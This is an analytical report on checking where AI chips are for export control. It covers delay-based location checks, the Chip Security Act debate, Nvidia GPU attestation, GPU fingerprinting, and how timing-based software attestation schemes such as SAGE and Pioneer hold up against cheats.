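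Fleet Intelligence serves the owner of the chips, while an export check has to work when the owner is the suspect. An honest company wants accurate information about its own machines, but a smuggler has no reason to run the software unless a regulator treats a missing report as a warning sign. A firmware update could add a location check to chips already in restricted countries, but their owners would have to install it.

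### Timing compared with inspection

In October 2026, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, in which Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compare several ways of checking where chips are. Feldgoise says in the interview with Tavenner that they required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

They considered physical inspections, video inspections, inspections of chips that owners mail in, inventory-management software and three kinds of geolocation: satellite positioning, guesses based on the networks a chip connects to, and delay measurements. They think only physical inspections and delay-based checks meet all four criteria. The others are not secure enough, and some are also inaccurate or hard to verify.

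Delay measurement is the least precise of the three geolocation methods. IAPS puts satellite positioning at roughly 3 to 100 m, network-based methods at 50 to 500 m and delay measurement at 10 to 1,000 km. It also cites recent delay algorithms with a median error below 10 km where landmark coverage is excellent. Satellite signals, however, are easy to forge and often don't reach inside a data centre. A regulator that only needs to know which country a chip is in can give up much of the precision for the better security of delay measurement.

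The CSET team compared the two methods that met the criteria by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and calculating each method's cost and the number of smuggled chips it would detect. Delay checks found at least as many smuggled chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario, which suggests that the ranking does not depend on one particular choice of input values.

The model's result still depends on assumptions shared by all its scenarios. One is the detection rate of delay checks, which has to be assumed because BIS does not yet use them and so has no enforcement record for them. If the assumed rate is wrong in every scenario, adding more scenarios will not correct it. Dollars per detected chip also does not capture all the value of a physical inspection. An inspector who opens a server rack may find evidence for a prosecution, which a slow reply to a delay check cannot provide.

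Feldgoise says that delay checks have "serious limitations." He and his colleagues recommend supplementing them with inspections, especially to follow up suspicious results. They would initially let companies use any method that meets the four criteria.

Avellar and Grunewald also looked for methods that could work within about a year. Their paper first appeared as an IAPS report, so it comes from the institute that published the original proposal for AI chips. They rated six ways of checking where a chip ends up:

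| Method | Use in export control today | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking shipping and sales documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Inspecting the site in person | Established | High | Invasive |
| Inspecting by remote video | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
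| Asking owners to return random chips at short notice | None yet | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based location verification | None yet | High | Not invasive |

Their high rating for returned chips seems to conflict with CSET's view that mail-in inspections are not secure enough, if both groups mean the same procedure. They agree about delay checks and in-person inspections.

Avellar and Grunewald point out that delay checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip without power or a network connection cannot answer. This is a serious gap, since smugglers can divert chips before anyone installs them. A chip that passes through three companies on its way to a data centre might first answer a challenge months after it left the factory, or never. Until it answers, the regulator has to rely on documents, which people can forge, or visit the warehouse.

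Inspection visits can also fail. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the American server manufacturer Super Micro, including an executive and a senior employee, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, the real servers had already gone to China, and the group replaced them with non-working replicas bearing copied labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. These are allegations, but they show that checking serial numbers by eye offers weak protection against people who know what an inspector will look at.

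Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to test whether the equipment works, look for tampered labels and check the credentials of the people they meet against names submitted in advance. A challenge to the device key would also help expose a dummy server, which cannot sign an answer without the original chip's key. The methods are more useful together because an inspector can find a real chip that is still in its box, which the landmark cannot. Avellar and Grunewald propose delay checks as a continuous first test, regular video inspections to support them, and in-person visits for high-risk sales or suspicious results.

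### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make location checks compulsory but would not require them to use response times. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced it in the Senate in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that his version covered high-performance AI chips in two export-control categories and required "chip security mechanisms" before export. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip, tampered with it or used it without permission. A bipartisan group of eight representatives introduced a House version the same month, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

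The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Within a year of the act becoming law, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require covered chips sent to or moved within a foreign country to have a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted them. The requirement would apply "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

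The mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits at the buyer's approved site. Rehman explains that delay checks are one of about four options, any one of which is enough, and that the Commerce Department decides which. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, which supports the bill, says the exporting companies choose. In practice the department's rules would settle this and determine how much the law achieves. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists a company's own declaration among the options and calls delay checks the toughest. A declaration would add little, since smugglers already falsify paperwork.

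Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, raises two objections. The first is that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a company that knows when inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment beforehand. The second is that the deadlines are longer than in the 2025 version, which Rehman attributes to industry pressure. The first objection looks sound because predictable audits would satisfy the law, although the Commerce Department could still require surprise inspections.

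### The argument over feasibility and trust

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had been much more positive in private. According to Newsroom America's summary of the November interview, Foster said they answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". He added that they never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account.

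According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, Foster argued in 2025 that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the technology needed for location checks, and independent experts agreed. IAPS reached a similar conclusion from Nvidia's technical documents. These views fit Foster's recollection, which would be weak evidence on its own because he wants the bill to pass.

The industry can fairly call location checks "new", and also "untested" if that means untested against real smugglers. "Infeasible" is hard to defend for the basic exchange between a chip and a server, though it could be true of a stricter rule requiring every chip to prove its location reliably wherever it is. The phrase "to the maximum extent practicable" allows the Commerce Department to ask for less.

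Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises a different objection, that a chip's location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore may run cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China, and no measurement of delay could tell the two apart. But if a chip registered in Singapore is really in Shanghai, the regulator needs to know its location. The article also argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, but the proposals for delay checks need only occasional confirmation of the country a chip is in.

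Other critics worry about what else the mechanism might do. In August 2025, Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported that US officials were discussing software or physical changes to chips to track their location. A week earlier, Beijing had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip the company sold in China. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes the Chinese regulator's claim that the chips can reveal their location and be shut down remotely. The regulator attributed this claim to unnamed American AI experts.

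Nvidia's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by an AI safety advocacy group, replies that the act explicitly forbids such features. But under the clause it quotes, nobody may read the act as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause does not ban these mechanisms, so a company could still add one voluntarily.

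A customer abroad might reasonably suspect that a government which can demand a location check today will demand a remote switch later, since supporters of location checks have also proposed ways to disable chips. IAPS suggests that regulators could disable or slow a chip whose location they cannot confirm. Foster told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill to keep unlicensed chips from starting up. A remote switch could leave an honest owner with a poor connection unable to use the chip, whereas a delay check alone would only prompt questions.

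The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) warns that the act would create an "attack surface", meaning new opportunities for hackers. The risk depends on the design, and a function that only signs a short challenge exposes little. But any new firmware can contain mistakes, which every chip of the same model would share.

IAPS argues that the method would let owners prove roughly where their chips are without allowing invasive monitoring. A 933 km circle around Osaka reveals very little. The registry is more sensitive, because it lists who owns which chips and where they are. Denser landmarks would also make the check more revealing, and IAPS hopes that they might eventually identify individual data centres. It acknowledges that finer resolution could harm privacy, and leaves open who would run the system and what oversight would prevent misuse.

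Supporters expect the checks to help American exporters, because officials who can verify where chips go may allow more sales. The CAIS Action Fund says that without the checks, BIS must choose between broad restrictions, which drive customers to Chinese suppliers, and more exports with more smuggling. A 2025 draft by Huizenga, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, also opens by supporting the supply of advanced computing to allies. Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology made a similar case in a letter that NBC News reported, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. They know the business well, but they could also gain customers from a law requiring more tracking. It is harder to predict whether foreign buyers would accept the checks, and CSIS asks whether such measures would preserve global trust in American technology.

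### The act and the defence bill

Congress has not passed the Chip Security Act as a separate law. In November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering adding to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. R Street objects that this route hinders debate on the proposal. Nvidia announced expanded export-control and national-security programmes on 30 November, shortly before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to Congress (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*).

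Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, reports that Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first backed a group of bills restricting chip sales to China on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) says his was the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills to the defense bill. The best known, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act is probably another, but when Faisal wrote on 4 December, the final text was not yet out and was due within days.

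Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure in the final text would very probably become law. If the final text includes the Chip Security Act as worded in March and the president signs the bill in December 2026, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement, and may choose audits instead of timed replies.

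## Tying the reply to a particular chip

Suppose a company registers a chip in Tokyo and secretly moves it to Shanghai. If another machine in Tokyo can produce the chip's replies, the landmark in Osaka will measure a short delay and calculate a distance limit that is correct for that machine but not for the chip. Tee and Happel call such a stand-in a decoy. More landmarks and better clocks won't expose the decoy, because the replies do come from Tokyo.

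A location check is therefore no more trustworthy than the chip's proof of identity. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes tamper-resistant units to monitor what AI chips do, notes that for a location check, a chip only has to prove reliably which chip it is. The paper predicts that location checks will become much more trustworthy if manufacturers protect the identity key better against physical extraction than they do today.

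### How a GPU signs a report about itself

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have been able to prove their identity since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. The ability belongs to a feature called confidential computing, which lets cloud customers process data on a rented GPU without the provider being able to read it. Nvidia publishes few technical details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how an H100 does this from patents, open-source code and intercepted messages between its software and hardware. The process has five main steps:

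1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a device key into the chip. Every chip has a different key, nobody can change it afterwards, and only a security processor inside the GPU can read it.
2. When the GPU starts, it mixes its secret with hashes of its own firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key. (A hash is a short value that changes if the underlying data changes.) The device key signs a certificate for this second key.
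3. The verifier sends a nonce. The GPU returns a report containing the nonce and 64 records with hashes of its firmware and settings, signed with the attestation key.
4. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key, through the device key, to Nvidia's root certificate. It also asks an Nvidia server whether any certificate is no longer valid.
5. The verifier compares the hashes with reference values from Nvidia.

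The nonce shows that the report was produced in response to a fresh challenge. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the documentation for the tools that check these reports, lists a matching nonce and a valid signature among the conditions the tools check, along with an identifier for the GPU. None of the listed items gives the GPU's location, so a regulator also needs the timing.

Copied labels can fool an inspector, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers only as a first screen and confirming the result by attestation from a chip that is switched on. They add that a rudimentary prototype of the delay-based check already works on the H100.

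Every step of the attestation depends on Nvidia, which issues the certificates, runs the server that checks them and supplies the reference values. An American export regulator may accept that, but a rival state using the same reports to verify a treaty would have to trust an American company whose design it could inspect only in part. When Gu and colleagues read an H100's control registers with confidential computing switched on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values, and no public document explains what each register does.

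### What the maker does not protect against

Nvidia's own description of its threat model is in a white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. The protections cover software attacks and "basic physical attacks", such as eavesdropping on the wires between the GPU and the rest of the computer. They exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service, in which the operator simply cuts the power or the network connection. (A regulator can treat the resulting silence as suspicious.)

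These exclusions make sense for a cloud customer. The provider has a reputation to lose, and Gu and colleagues write that sophisticated attacks on a modern GPU are technically difficult and likely to ruin it. In export control, however, the suspect owns the chip and can work on it in private for years. Tee and Happel cite research showing that someone with physical access can defeat protections of this kind.

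Extracting one key may not be enough for a smuggler. Each device key is different, so an extracted key can cover for only one registered chip, and each failed attempt may destroy valuable hardware. Someone who wants to hide 5,000 chips needs 5,000 keys, unless a flaw shared by the whole chip model makes them easier to extract. A government that wants to hide a few dozen chips has a much smaller task. Nvidia can revoke a key once it learns that somebody has copied it, but the signatures won't reveal the copying because they are the same as those from the original key.

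Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes the gap between commercial attestation and attestation that could resist a state with physical access as "substantial" but "narrowing". The paper argues that regulators should ask for hardware that shows signs of tampering, the standard the International Atomic Energy Agency applies to nuclear material, instead of hardware that nobody can break. That is a more realistic goal, but the signs have to reach the verifier. A distant landmark server cannot detect a broken seal, so an inspector would have to see it. Some designs would erase the key when someone breaks into the enclosure, so that the chip could no longer answer. According to Ansari, their designers warn that high physical security could take several years to achieve.

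### When the owner is the suspect

For a door lock, the main worry is usually mafia fraud, in which an outsider exploits an honest prover. For an AI chip's location check, the likely cheat is the chip's owner, because hardly anyone would gain by making an honest company's distant chip look near. An owner who acts alone and tries to make a chip abroad appear closer commits distance fraud, which a fresh challenge and the speed of light prevent. An owner who also places a helper near the landmark is attempting something closer to terrorist fraud, though the helper may be a second machine that the owner controls.

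The usual defence against terrorist fraud is to ensure that a prover can't fully help an accomplice without giving away its key. This works badly here because a company that copies a key onto its own machine loses nothing if that machine can impersonate the chip indefinitely, and may want it to.

The protection therefore depends on keeping the key unreadable even to the chip's owner, as O'Gara and colleagues conclude. Without the key, a helper in Tokyo has to forward each challenge to the chip in Shanghai, and the Osaka landmark waits at least 13.6 ms for a reply by fibre. An owner who can read the key can give it to the helper, which then signs the challenge itself. The landmark measures a normal delay for Tokyo, so no time limit can distinguish the helper from an honest chip there.

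*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also describes a version in which the chip does the timing. The chip contacts a landmark, perhaps without identifying itself, and then signs a limited statement, for example that it is in a permitted area. This would let honest owners reveal less about their sites. But the clock would be inside the suspect's hardware, so the hardware would have to protect it as well as the key.

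### Fingerprints instead of keys

Tee and Happel propose to identify a GPU by the small physical differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model, so that there is no stored key to extract. A program can turn these differences into a fingerprint, a list of numbers that varies from chip to chip.

Their scheme starts with a registration phase, in which each chip runs the program before it goes on sale and someone records the resulting fingerprint. In the later verification phase, a trusted server periodically asks the chip to run the program again, compares the new fingerprint with the recorded one and times the reply. If each chip had only one fingerprint, its owner could save it at the first check and have a decoy send it at every later one. The program therefore takes a random number, called a seed, which changes the fingerprint and serves as the challenge. The server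 uses each seed only once, and there must be too many possible seeds for the owner to try them all in advance.

The server can check only seeds it has already recorded for that chip, so registration could take a long time. A weekly check for five years would need 260 seeds. At eight runs per seed, as in the experiment, and 2.9 seconds per run, registration would occupy each chip for about 100 minutes. The records would also have to stay secret, because anyone who had them could answer for the chip. By contrast, a verifier that relies on a device key needs only a public certificate.

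The program adapts an earlier method by Hohentanner and others. A GPU contains many processors that work in parallel (132 in an H200). One task on each processor races to read a shared counter and increase it by one, and the number it reads gives its place in the order of arrival. This order depends partly on the individual chip. The race repeats over many rounds. In each round, the seed selects which task competes on each processor and sets a short random delay before it starts. Tee and Happel improved the program by trial and error because the inner workings of GPUs are proprietary.

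They tested it on 24 rented H200s, running the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. For each GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the registration records and the other two as later checks, and combined the results over the possible ways of dividing the runs. They identified a GPU by finding the recorded fingerprint with the smallest total difference from the new one.

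A single new run matched the right GPU 98.8% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 97.3% to 99.5%. Some runs differed unusually strongly from other runs on the same GPU. Using the better match from two new runs removed the resulting errors and raised accuracy to 100%, with an interval of 98.5% to 100%. In a separate test with eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

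This is a good result for chips of the same model, and a decoy is likely to be the same model as the chip it stands in for. But picking the closest match among 24 GPUs is easier than checking hundreds of thousands. Even an error rate of 1.5%, which the second interval does not rule out, would mean 1,500 errors in every 100,000 checks. The intervals also appear to treat the runs as independent, although they all came from the same 24 chips, so they give little idea of how other chips would behave. A regulator usually knows which chip is supposed to be answering, and needs to know how often a different chip would come close enough to pass. The experiment did not measure this, because it set no threshold for passing.

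Tee and Happel acknowledge three limits. First, telling more GPUs apart would probably take more runs at both registration and verification. Second, they have not shown that fingerprints stay stable over a chip's life, through transport, restarts and changes of temperature. A factory record is useless if ordinary shipping changes the chip's fingerprint. Third, the scheme fails if an owner can simulate the chip well enough to produce its fingerprint in time without having the chip there. They suggest repeatedly trying to break the program, preferably with the manufacturer's inside knowledge, and keeping several programs so that an owner who has beaten one may face another at the next check. Having several programs would make cheating harder, but it wouldn't prove that any of them is secure.

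*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes another fingerprint, meant for cloud customers whose rented GPUs offer no attestation. It is a map of how long each processor in the GPU takes to reach different parts of memory. On one graphics card under full load for six hours, every later map had a correlation of at least 0.9997 with the first. The method also told two cards apart without error, but they were different products, so the test was easier than Tee and Happel's. The map does not change with a seed either.

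Alpay and Alpay combined the fingerprint with network delays and located one GPU within 44 km of its claimed data centre. They argue that the fingerprint prevents a relay because a proxy could not reproduce the chip's map. In the experiment, however, they measured the delays with ordinary probes of the host computer, not by timing the GPU as it produced its fingerprint. Hashing the two results into one certificate makes later changes detectable but does not prove that the same machine produced both. Alpay and Alpay consider the manufacturer's attestation stronger wherever it is available.

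### The cost of a three-second answer

A run of Tee and Happel's program takes about 2.9 seconds. The verifier has to subtract an assumed computing time from the response time, because otherwise the distance limit would be 290,000 km, about three quarters of the way to the Moon.

A 1% variation in a 2.9-second run is 29 ms, long enough for a signal to travel about 2,900 km through fibre and back. Tee and Happel warn that a chip's owner could hide extra travel time in such variation, or gain time by making the program run faster. If the program ran 7% faster, saving about 0.2 seconds, the chip could be anywhere on Earth. They report the typical length of a run but not how much it varies, so their experiment gives no distance limit.

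A full attestation has the same problem on a smaller scale. *EnclaveX* (2026), a study of confidential computing for AI, timed 100 attestations of an H200 together with its host processor, all on one machine to exclude network delay. The attestations took 1.161 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 31 ms, which is long enough for a signal to travel through about 3,100 km of fibre and back.

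A location check can instead time only a short signature over the challenge. *AI Compute Governance Verifying AI Chip Location*, a forum post, estimates that signing probably takes either less than 1 ms or a constant amount of time. The table shows how far away a chip could be if a 1% variation in the time each computation takes went unnoticed.

| Computation inside the timed step | Duration | Extra distance from a 1% variation |
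|---|---|---|
| Short signature (estimate) | Under 1 ms | Under 1 km |
| Full attestation of processor and GPU | 1.16 s | About 1,160 km |
| One fingerprint run | 2.9 s | About 2,900 km |
| Two fingerprint runs in one reply | 5.8 s | About 5,800 km |

With a signature, the verifier can also take the safer option of not subtracting the signing time. A signing time of 1 ms would then add 100 km to the limit, which is tolerable except near a border or where a chip has almost no time to spare, as in the Tokyo example.

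If the verifier asked for Tee and Happel's fingerprint after the timed step, a decoy near the landmark could give the quick replies while the real chip abroad calculated the fingerprint. The verifier would then attribute the decoy's location to the real chip. This is possible because the fingerprint depends only on the chip and the seed, whereas the signature at the end of Brands and Chaum's protocol covers the timed replies.

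## Timing a program that checks itself

A device key identifies a chip only while the key stays secret, and Nvidia's A100, unlike its successor, the H100, cannot sign reports about itself. Software-based attestation tries to check what a device is running without a stored secret. The verifier sends a challenge, and a program on the device uses it to calculate a checksum, a number that summarises the program's own code. The verifier has a copy of the code, so it can calculate the correct checksum and compare the two.

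A correct checksum doesn't prove that a program is unaltered, because an altered program could keep a clean copy of the original and calculate the checksum from that. But directing the calculations to the copy would take extra work. Designers therefore try to write the code so that any tampering makes the answer either wrong or late.

### From SWATT to Pioneer

SWATT, which Seshadri, Perrig and others published in 2004, applies this idea to small embedded devices such as sensors. The program reads the device's memory in an unpredictable order that depends on the challenge. Malicious code has to check whether each read would expose a change, and these checks add up to a measurable delay. SWATT covers the whole memory, so it becomes too slow on large computers.

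A year later, *Pioneer* (Seshadri, Luk et al., 2005) applied the method to an ordinary PC. Its program first calculates a checksum over itself. If the checksum is correct and on time, the program hashes a second program, sends the hash to the verifier and starts the second program. The PC may contain any amount of malicious software, but the verifier must know the PC's exact hardware, and the PC must be unable to contact any machine except the verifier during the test.

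The verifier also has to decide how long the test should run. Let $a$ be the most time a cheat could save by other means, such as a faster network connection. Let $o$ be the number of processor cycles that tampering adds to each pass through the checksum loop, and $c$ the number of cycles per second. Tampering costs more time than the cheat can save if the number of passes $n$ satisfies

$$n > \frac{c\,a}{o}.$$

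In the experiment, the smallest slowdown from tampering was 0.6 cycles per pass on a 2.8 GHz processor. The team set $a$ at 0.2516 ms, almost all of which was the longest network round trip they had seen. With these values, the formula gives a minimum of about 1.17 million passes. The team used 2.5 million to allow for variation in the network, which made the smallest slowdown about 0.54 ms in a run of roughly 49 ms.

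The team tested honest and altered code every two minutes for two hours from each of two places on the same local network. The altered code always answered late. From one place, 5 of the 60 honest answers were also late, which the team attributed to a poor estimate of the network delay. So even inside one organisation's network, variation in delay could be as large as the effect of tampering.

### SAGE on an A100

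Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, adapted the method to the A100. As far as they knew, nobody had done this for a GPU before. The intended user is someone who rents a GPU and distrusts the operating system and other software on the computer that contains it. The verifier is a program in a sealed-off SGX enclave on that computer's Intel processor. The check works as follows:

1. The enclave copies the checking program into a buffer in the GPU's memory. The program takes up only the start of the 524,288-byte buffer, and pseudorandom values fill the rest.
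2. The enclave sends a separate challenge for each of the GPU's 108 multiprocessors (the units that do its calculations) and starts timing.
3. Each multiprocessor uses its challenge to choose which parts of the buffer to read and mixes what it reads into a running checksum.
4. The GPU adds the results together and returns the total. The enclave checks the time and compares the total with its own calculation.
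5. The enclave and the GPU agree on a secret key for encrypting and authenticating later messages.
6. The GPU hashes the user's program together with a random number from the enclave. If the hash is correct, the checking program starts the user's program directly, so that no other software can run in between.

The fifth step is difficult because the two sides share no secret to begin with, and malicious software on the computer can read and change their messages. The enclave picks a random number $a$ and calculates

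$$v_0 = g^a \bmod p, \qquad v_1 = H(v_0), \qquad v_2 = H(v_1),$$

where $g$ and $p$ are public numbers and $H$ is a hash function. It sends only $v_2$, which also serves as the challenge. The GPU replies with a hash of its own and an authentication code that requires the checksum. Anyone who sees the challenge could eventually calculate the checksum, but when the reply is due, only a GPU running the genuine code should have it. The checksum therefore works like a password that is valid for about half a second.

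The two sides then reveal the earlier values in their chains of hashes, so each can confirm that it is still talking to the same party. The GPU picks its own random number $b$ and sends $g^b \bmod p$, and both can now calculate the key $g^{ab} \bmod p$. The GPU gets its random numbers from processors racing to use the same memory, much as Tee and Happel get their fingerprints. Ivanov and colleagues proved with Tamarin that the key stays secret if the checksum stays secret for long enough. The timing determines whether the checksum stays secret that long.

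### Six design requirements

The checking program has to meet six requirements:

| Requirement | What it is meant to prevent | How SAGE tries to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| The fastest possible code | Saving time with better code and using it to tamper | Hand-tuned machine instructions |
| Full use of the chip | Running other work at the same time | Work for every multiprocessor and register |
| A predictable run time | Hiding a delay in normal variation | The same number and type of instructions in every pass |
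| A checksum that depends on the challenge | Preparing the answer or reusing an old one | Fresh challenges in every test |
| A fixed order of operations | Rearranging the calculation to save time | Alternating operations whose order affects the result |
| Complicated memory access | Redirecting a few predictable reads to a clean copy | Reads in a pseudorandom order |

Registers, the small, fast storage slots next to a processor's calculating units, help meet the second requirement. The checking program gives 32 registers to each thread (one of the many parallel strands of its calculation), which leaves none free. Altered code that needs another register has to use shared memory, where access takes about 30 cycles rather than 4.

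Main memory is far slower, at about 250 to 500 cycles per read. If the program did nothing during each read, a cheat could use the time for other calculations, so the program fills the wait with additions and shifts that contribute to the checksum.

The first requirement is the hardest to meet. Nvidia publishes little about the A100's machine instructions, so the researchers had to work out the format from existing programs. Their hand-tuned code ran about 230% faster than the version Nvidia's tools produced at the highest optimisation setting. If the verifier had based its time limit on that slower version, a cheater running the hand-tuned code would have had more than two thirds of the allowed time to spare.

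### What the timing revealed

Ivanov and colleagues timed three versions of the checking program. They also timed the plain version with one added instruction that does nothing, to represent the smallest possible tampering.

| Version | Average time on the GPU | Share of the GPU's peak speed | Time to calculate the expected answer, AMD / Intel processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.4941 s | 99% | 21.6 s / 102 s |
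| Plain, with one extra instruction | 0.4977 s | 98% | 21.6 s / 102 s |
| Self-modifying | 0.1309 s | 75% | 9.99 s / 47 s |
| Self-modifying, with an inner loop | 12.40 s | 100% | 497 s / 2,337 s |

Over 100 runs, the plain version's time had a standard deviation of 0.9 ms. The researchers set the limit 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds, and estimated that about 0.5% of honest runs would exceed it and need repeating. They gave 0.4966 seconds as the minimum time with the extra instruction, and concluded that nobody could insert even one instruction without being detected.

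This precision is impressive, but the paper's word "impossible" is too strong. The gap between the limit and the fastest altered run was only 0.2 ms, less than a quarter of the standard deviation. A hundred runs on one machine are weak evidence of how often an altered program would pass in thousands of tests, or on GPUs that run a little hotter or cooler.

The plain version also lacks one of the defences that SAGE needs. A cheat could run altered code from one part of memory while calculating the checksum from a clean copy in another. To detect this, the full design uses the current checksum to rewrite one of its own instructions on every pass, so the cheat has to keep changing both copies.

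On the A100, a rewritten instruction takes effect only after the old one has left the instruction cache, the fast memory that holds upcoming instructions. Ivanov and colleagues found no way to force the old one out except to make the loop larger than the cache. The loop grew from 428 instructions to 8,342, and the GPU repeatedly had to wait for new ones. Its speed fell to 75% of the peak, which leaves idle time that altered code could use. The researchers acknowledge that this makes inserted instructions harder to detect.

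An inner loop restored full speed, but the Intel processor then needed 39 minutes to calculate the expected answer, which the researchers consider impractical. None of the tested versions combines the full defence, full speed and a reasonably quick check. The researchers think Nvidia could solve the problem by adding an instruction that clears the cache, with little or no change to the hardware.

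The paper's calculation of how much of the buffer the checksum covers also contains an error. The paper puts the chance that a run never reads a particular location at 0.082 and calls this negligible, but 8% is not negligible, and the printed formula gives about 15%. The formula assumes only a million reads. If each of the GPU's 216 groups of threads made one read in each of the 100,000 passes, the chance would be about 1 in $10^{18}$, so the design is probably sound on this point.

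The check does not slow the user's program afterwards. A large matrix multiplication took about 215 million cycles with or without SAGE. The check itself took about 760 million cycles, so it suits long jobs better than short ones. A user with confidential data also has to wait for the enclave to confirm the checksum before sending the data.

### The quickest way to cheat

A time limit is only as reliable as the designers' estimate of how quickly a cheat could respond. Seshadri and colleagues said that proving their code was the fastest possible was an open problem. They found places in the code where an extra instruction added no time, and described one way of redirecting memory reads that their version would not detect.

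Ivanov and colleagues' calculation reaches the GPU's peak speed, which means that the GPU has no idle time. They argue that the calculation therefore cannot be optimised further, but this does not follow, because a shorter series of instructions might give the same checksum. According to their survey of earlier work, Gligor and Woo (2019) proved that a family of checksums was optimal, but only for an idealised computer on which every operation takes the same time. Those checksums also take minutes to calculate.

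Genuinity, an earlier scheme published in 2003, shows how such estimates can go wrong. A remote PC had to compute a checksum that also depended on side effects inside the processor, such as cache contents. The scheme's designers expected that a cheat would have to simulate the whole processor. They calculated that even an ideal simulator on a much faster PC would take 35% longer than an honest machine, and used that time as the limit.

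In *Side effects are not sufficient to authenticate software*, Shankar, Chew and Tygar (2004) avoided full simulation by writing an altered program that reproduced only the side effects its own changes would have disturbed. It returned the correct checksum in 6.38 seconds, 35% longer than the unaltered program's 4.71 seconds and almost exactly at the limit. A second pair of programs, compiled differently, showed a 42% difference, which would have been too slow.

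In *An analysis of proposed attacks against genuinity tests* (2004), Genuinity's designers, Kennell and Jamieson, replied that Shankar and colleagues had not attacked a complete test. The critics had used a Pentium 4 instead of the original Pentium and included only two of the side effects. On the original Pentium, according to the reply, the instruction cache would have exposed the altered code. Every test also arranges its code differently, so a cheat would have to analyse each one, and the critics had left out the time this would take.

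These objections are fair, though Shankar and colleagues report that Genuinity's designers had repeatedly refused to share their code. The experiment shows that full simulation may not be the quickest way to cheat, and that a time limit based on simulation speed may be too long, but it does not prove that the original Genuinity was broken.

*On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices* (Castelluccia et al., 2009) challenges the assumptions behind the schemes for small devices, some of which rely on tight time limits and others on a lack of free memory in which to hide malicious code. The paper presents two general attacks, one that reuses fragments of the device's legitimate code and another that compresses that code to make room. It also presents specific attacks on SWATT and a related scheme called ICE.

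Perrig, who helped design SWATT and Pioneer, also worked on SAGE. The pseudorandom values that fill SAGE's buffer are hard to compress, which keeps an attacker from making room for hidden code that way. But an A100 has tens of gigabytes of memory outside that half-megabyte buffer, so SAGE still has to detect hidden code by the delay it causes.

### Different hardware and outside help

The verifier can set the right time limit only if it knows exactly what hardware it is timing. SAGE assumes the verifier knows the GPU's model, number of cores, memory design and clock speed. Cloud customers can often trust what the provider tells them about these, but an export regulator may suspect the owner of lying about them.

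Shankar and colleagues point out that processors of the same model often come in versions with different clock speeds, and that the clock speed did not affect Genuinity's checksum. A cheat who declares a 2 GHz processor but uses a 3 GHz one therefore has 50% more cycles than the verifier allows for. SAGE is more sensitive to such errors because its limit is tighter. The extra instruction in its evaluation lengthened the run by only 0.7%, so a clock that ran 0.7% faster than declared would have hidden it.

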